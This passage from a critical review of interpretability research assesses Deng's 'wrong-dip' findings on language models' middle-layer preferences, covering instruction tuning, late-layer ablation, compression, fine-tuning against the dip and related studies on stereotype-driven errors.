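Transplantation can also mislead, because a model's learned associations can override the vector it receives. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the vector for "broccoli" from a prompt that described it as purple and inserted it into a question about whether an unnamed thing was green or purple. The model still answered "green". Across four models, the transplants' faithfulness to the source prompt fell by an average of 18.84% when an object had a strong usual colour. Gong and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting the logits that the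 model produced without a transplant.

A fixed tendency of this kind is unlikely to create a dip in Deng's data, because it would affect both prompts in a pair and cancel in the DiD. But it could overwhelm the effect of the transplanted vector and make a real dip look small. Llama's 0.023 may mean that its middle layers have almost no wrong preference, or that they have one that the neutral prompt doesn't reveal.

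### Instruction tuning and model family

Deng compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to test whether tuning enlarges the causal dip. The table gives the average change over the 278 pairs and the paired $t$ statistic, which is conventionally significant beyond about ±2.

| Model | Change in causal dip | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
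| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters upwards is large and consistent, but the decrease in Llama is weak evidence of a reversal. Even if tuning had no effect in any of nine comparisons, there would be roughly a one in six chance of at least one reaching this level of significance. The pairs also share templates and vocabulary, so they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger than the $t$ values imply.

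Deng attributes the differences to each developer's *alignment recipe*, meaning the data and methods used after pretraining. But the families also differ in architecture and pretraining, and only one is represented by a series of model sizes. The comparison also does not seem to adjust for logit scale, which instruction tuning could change.

The pattern across model families also depends on the task. Deng wrote 200 more pairs about *role binding*, which test whether the model keeps track of who did what to whom. The causal dip rose from 0.05 on the original pairs to 0.29 on these pairs for Llama-3-8B, and from 0.16 to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B. So Llama does form wrong preferences in its middle layers when it has to assign roles. Deng therefore regards negation as one example of a broader difficulty in assembling relations.

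Results from a harder set of role-binding prompts only partly support this. Answers were most fragile when the prompt contained two relations, but the dip did not grow steadily as the prompts became more complex. Deng discarded the hardest level after seeing the results, because its prompts repeated the relation near the question.

### Removing the last layers' contributions

If late layers rescue wrong preferences, weakening them should mainly affect the pairs with large dips. Deng multiplied the contributions of the last 15% of blocks (a block is one layer's attention and MLP together) by a factor $\alpha$ and lowered it from 1 to 0. At $\alpha=0$, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. Deng then compared the third of pairs with the largest dips with the third with the smallest:

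| Model and task | Answers flipped, large dips | Answers flipped, small dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, role binding | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The small loss of accuracy occurred on the original pairs. At these rates, at least 10% of all role-binding answers flipped, even if none in the middle third did. The percentages would match 17 of 58 pairs against 2 of 58, so the contrast probably depends on fewer than 20 flips.

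Deng takes the experiment as causal confirmation of late rescue. But setting $\alpha$ to zero yields nearly the same measurement as the dip itself. If $h_k$ is the vector on entry to the last blocks, the final vector becomes

$$h_L^{(\alpha)}=h_k+\alpha\sum_{j\ge k}F_j,$$

which is just $h_k$ when $\alpha=0$. The model then normalizes and unembeds $h_k$, exactly as the logit lens does. In the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this gives the lens reading at about 86% of the depth, which lies inside the window where Deng looks for the dip. An answer flips if the DiD at that depth has the wrong sign, and every such pair has a positive dip by definition. In the invented example the DiD has already recovered to 0.6 by 85%, so the answer would survive.

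If Deng sorted the pairs by the raw-lens dip, as the size of the reported values suggests, pairs with small dips could therefore hardly flip. The experiment shows that the last blocks determine some of the model's answers, but it adds little evidence that middle layers *causally* hold a wrong preference in those pairs. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ are more informative because the later blocks still contribute, but the flip rates Deng highlights seem to be for complete removal.

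### Which answers compression breaks

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Deng proposes using the dip to predict which answers will flip after compression. The main test used *low-rank compression*, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one built from its strongest directions. When Deng compressed late MLPs in small Qwen2.5 models, pairs with large dips in the intact model were 3–7 times as likely to flip. Compressing middle MLPs or storing all the weights as 8-bit integers caused flips that the dip did not predict.

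Compressing the late layers gives better evidence than setting the last blocks to zero, because the compressed layers still run and the flips don't follow from the definition of the dip. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pairs that failed under compression had about twice the average dip of those that survived (0.99 against 0.48 in the base model, and 1.24 against 0.62 in the tuned one). But at least 94% of answers survived, so the averages for the failed pairs come from at most about 17 pairs.

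Deleting whole late blocks gave a similar result in both families. The dip averaged 1.22 for failures and 0.43 for survivors in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.94 for failures and 0.62 for survivors in Llama-3-8B. If the deleted blocks were the last ones, deleting them is again close to taking a lens reading inside the dip's window. That would explain why the raw-lens dip predicts failures even in Llama, where transplantation shows almost no wrong preference.

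Further tests did not support the contrast between late and middle layers. Removing half of the channels in middle MLPs also broke mainly the pairs with large dips, with $p$ values of 0.011 in Qwen and 0.042 in Llama. Low-rank compression of the middle layers did the same on role binding. Damage to the middle layers may create wrong preferences that late layers cannot fix. If so, a failure under middle-layer damage could mean either that the late correction is missing or that the error is larger.

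The contrast with *quantization*, which stores weights at lower precision, was more consistent. Neither 8-bit nor 3-bit storage broke pairs with large dips more often than others. The few failures under milder quantization were better predicted by the lead of the intact model's answer at the output, which had a correlation of about −0.3, than by the dip, at roughly 0.1. Deng recommends using the dip to assess structural compression and the final lead to assess quantization.

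Pairs with large dips may also have smaller final leads, which any damage to the last layers could overturn. Deng does not report whether the dip still predicts structural failures among pairs with equal final leads, and this omission weakens the first recommendation.

### Training the dip away

Deng also tried to remove the dip by fine-tuning. All the training runs adjusted only small added matrices. One version trained the model just to give the right answers. Another added a penalty whenever the logit lens favoured the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the depth. In outline, with $m^{\text{right}}_\ell$ for the right answer's lead over the wrong one,

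$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\,-m^{\text{right}}_\ell\big).$$

The penalty acts on lens readings, so a smaller dip under the lens would prove little. Deng therefore measured the trained models again by transplantation:

| Causal dip | Before training | Answers only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
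| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Training with the penalty reduced the causal dip in the Qwen models by 67% and 70%. Training on answers alone enlarged it by a factor of up to 2.8, even though both versions were almost perfectly accurate. The ordinary fine-tuning loss scores only the output, so it does not penalize a wrong preference in the middle layers if later layers correct it.

The penalty also made Qwen2.5-7B more robust to low-rank compression of its middle layers. On 240 new pairs with different verbs, facts and sentence frames, the compressed model was 94.3% accurate, compared with 87.2% after training on answers alone and 69.6% before training. The improvement appeared in all three training runs and was significant in two.

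Compressing the late layers gave a different result. The model trained on answers alone still scored 99.9%, and the one trained with the penalty scored 100%. The first model's causal dip was more than five times as large, so it should have been more fragile if a large dip made a model depend on its late layers. Training may have strengthened that model's late correction enough to survive the compression, but in that case the size of the dip is not a general measure of how easily late compression breaks a model.

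Deng suggests monitoring the dip during training because it still distinguishes training methods after their accuracy has levelled off. Across five methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the final dips were 0.66, 0.56, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, and accuracy after middle compression was 88.7%, 85.0%, 90.0%, 97.5% and 97.5%, respectively. The second method is an exception to the monotonic relationship Deng reports, since it had a smaller dip than the first but lower accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, training only the last quarter of the layers preserved 96.3% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the penalty. Apart from the comparison on 240 pairs, the results come from single training runs.

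In another experiment, Deng trained both families to reverse their preferences. Qwen2.5-7B learned the new answers but kept a large dip, and its commit depth rose from 0.52 to 0.64, as if its late layers had overridden the old preference. Llama-3-8B's commit depth fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41, which Deng interprets as a rewrite in the middle layers. This comparison seems to use the raw lens, although Deng warns about comparing families with it.

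### From single tokens to free text

Nearly all of these results concern the scores of two candidate tokens. Deng also wrote 96 short scenarios and had the models generate free-form answers. Removing the late blocks flipped the answers in 50% of the scenarios with large dips and 36% of those with small dips, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.24$).

Deng then scored the same scenarios by the probability of each complete answer phrase. Llama-3-8B's accuracy without damage rose from 54% to 85%, so much of the original failure was in producing an answer in the required form. When Deng also measured the dip on phrases, 48% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers flipped in the high-dip group and none flipped in the low-dip group.

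The dip may matter when instruction-tuned models write freely, as in ordinary conversation, but Deng has no significant result for this case. The damage used in the earlier tests overturned up to 99% of these models' answers, which left too few unchanged answers to compare. When Deng reduced the damage, weakening the late blocks hardly affected accuracy until accuracy collapsed, while even the mildest late compression reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 4%.

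### Related evidence from other studies

No one seems to have independently replicated the wrong-dip yet. At submission, Deng had promised to release the code, prompts and results but had not done so. The closest check is *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), which compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and has published code. Zhou measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the model's final output, which corresponds to the agreement version of steady refinement.

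In all six pairs, the tuned model stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network. The difference remained when Zhou compared only positions where the two models ended with similar confidence, and it averaged 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 nats with a tuned lens. Replacing the late MLPs of base models with those of the tuned versions made their predictions settle later by this measure, and the reverse swap made tuned models settle earlier. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect.

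A model can settle on a prediction later without first preferring a wrong answer. It might give two good candidates similar probabilities for longer, or keep its distribution spread out. The delay in the six pairs, which include Llama 3.1 8B, therefore need not conflict with the reversal that Deng found in Llama-3-8B. The delay also depends on the text. When Zhou used continuations written by the base models and again matched the final confidence, the difference shrank to 0.03 nats, with an uncertainty range that included zero, although the matching was imperfect.

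A case study in Gemma 3 4B also gives reason to doubt that these late changes are mainly corrections. Zhou replaced the tuned model's late MLPs with those of the base model. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the unaltered model's answers on about 95% of assistant-style prompts. But with the base MLPs, accuracy on 60 multiple-choice questions fell only from 52% to 48%, and accuracy on 40 reasoning problems rose from 85% to 93%. In this model, the late MLPs seem to affect the style of an answer more than its correctness.

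*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of written reasoning, reports that the answer's probability often rose sharply in the last layers, and more so in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. This parallels the growth of the dip with model size. Patchscopes and the tuned lens gave broadly similar results to the logit lens. However, the probability can rise late from near chance without an earlier preference for a wrong answer, so the finding is better evidence for late decisions than for late correction. "Correction" has a different sense in the work of Patrawala and colleagues, where adjacent layers partly cancel each other's updates whether or not an answer is wrong.

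Instruction tuning can also strengthen harmful late changes, much like overthinking but without false examples. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026; a different Deng) adapted short stories from BBQ, an existing test of social bias, and used only those with clear evidence against a particular person. The models were then asked whether the evidence applied to that person. The right answer was always "yes", but models sometimes answered "no" when that answer matched a stereotype about the person's group.

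Deng and colleagues added a warning against stereotyping and collected 30 failures and 30 correct answers from each of three tuned models. Under the logit lens, at least one intermediate layer favoured "yes" before the final "no" in 87% of failures in Llama-3.1-8B, 50% in Mistral-7B and 97% in Gemma-3-27B. They contrast this with 0% of the correct answers, but that figure is 0% by definition because the pattern requires a final "no" and correct answers end in "yes".

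Removing ten attention heads corrected 83% of the failures in Llama, 80% in Mistral and 17% in Gemma, and left most of the correct answers unchanged. But every right answer was "yes", so removing heads that simply favour "no" would produce the same result. Testing questions whose right answer is "no" would show whether the heads suppress evidence or just favour "no". The gap in late layers between questions that matched a stereotype and those that did not was much larger in the tuned models than in the base models, so tuning probably contributes to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such failures without the added warning rose from 1.3% before tuning to 6.2% after.
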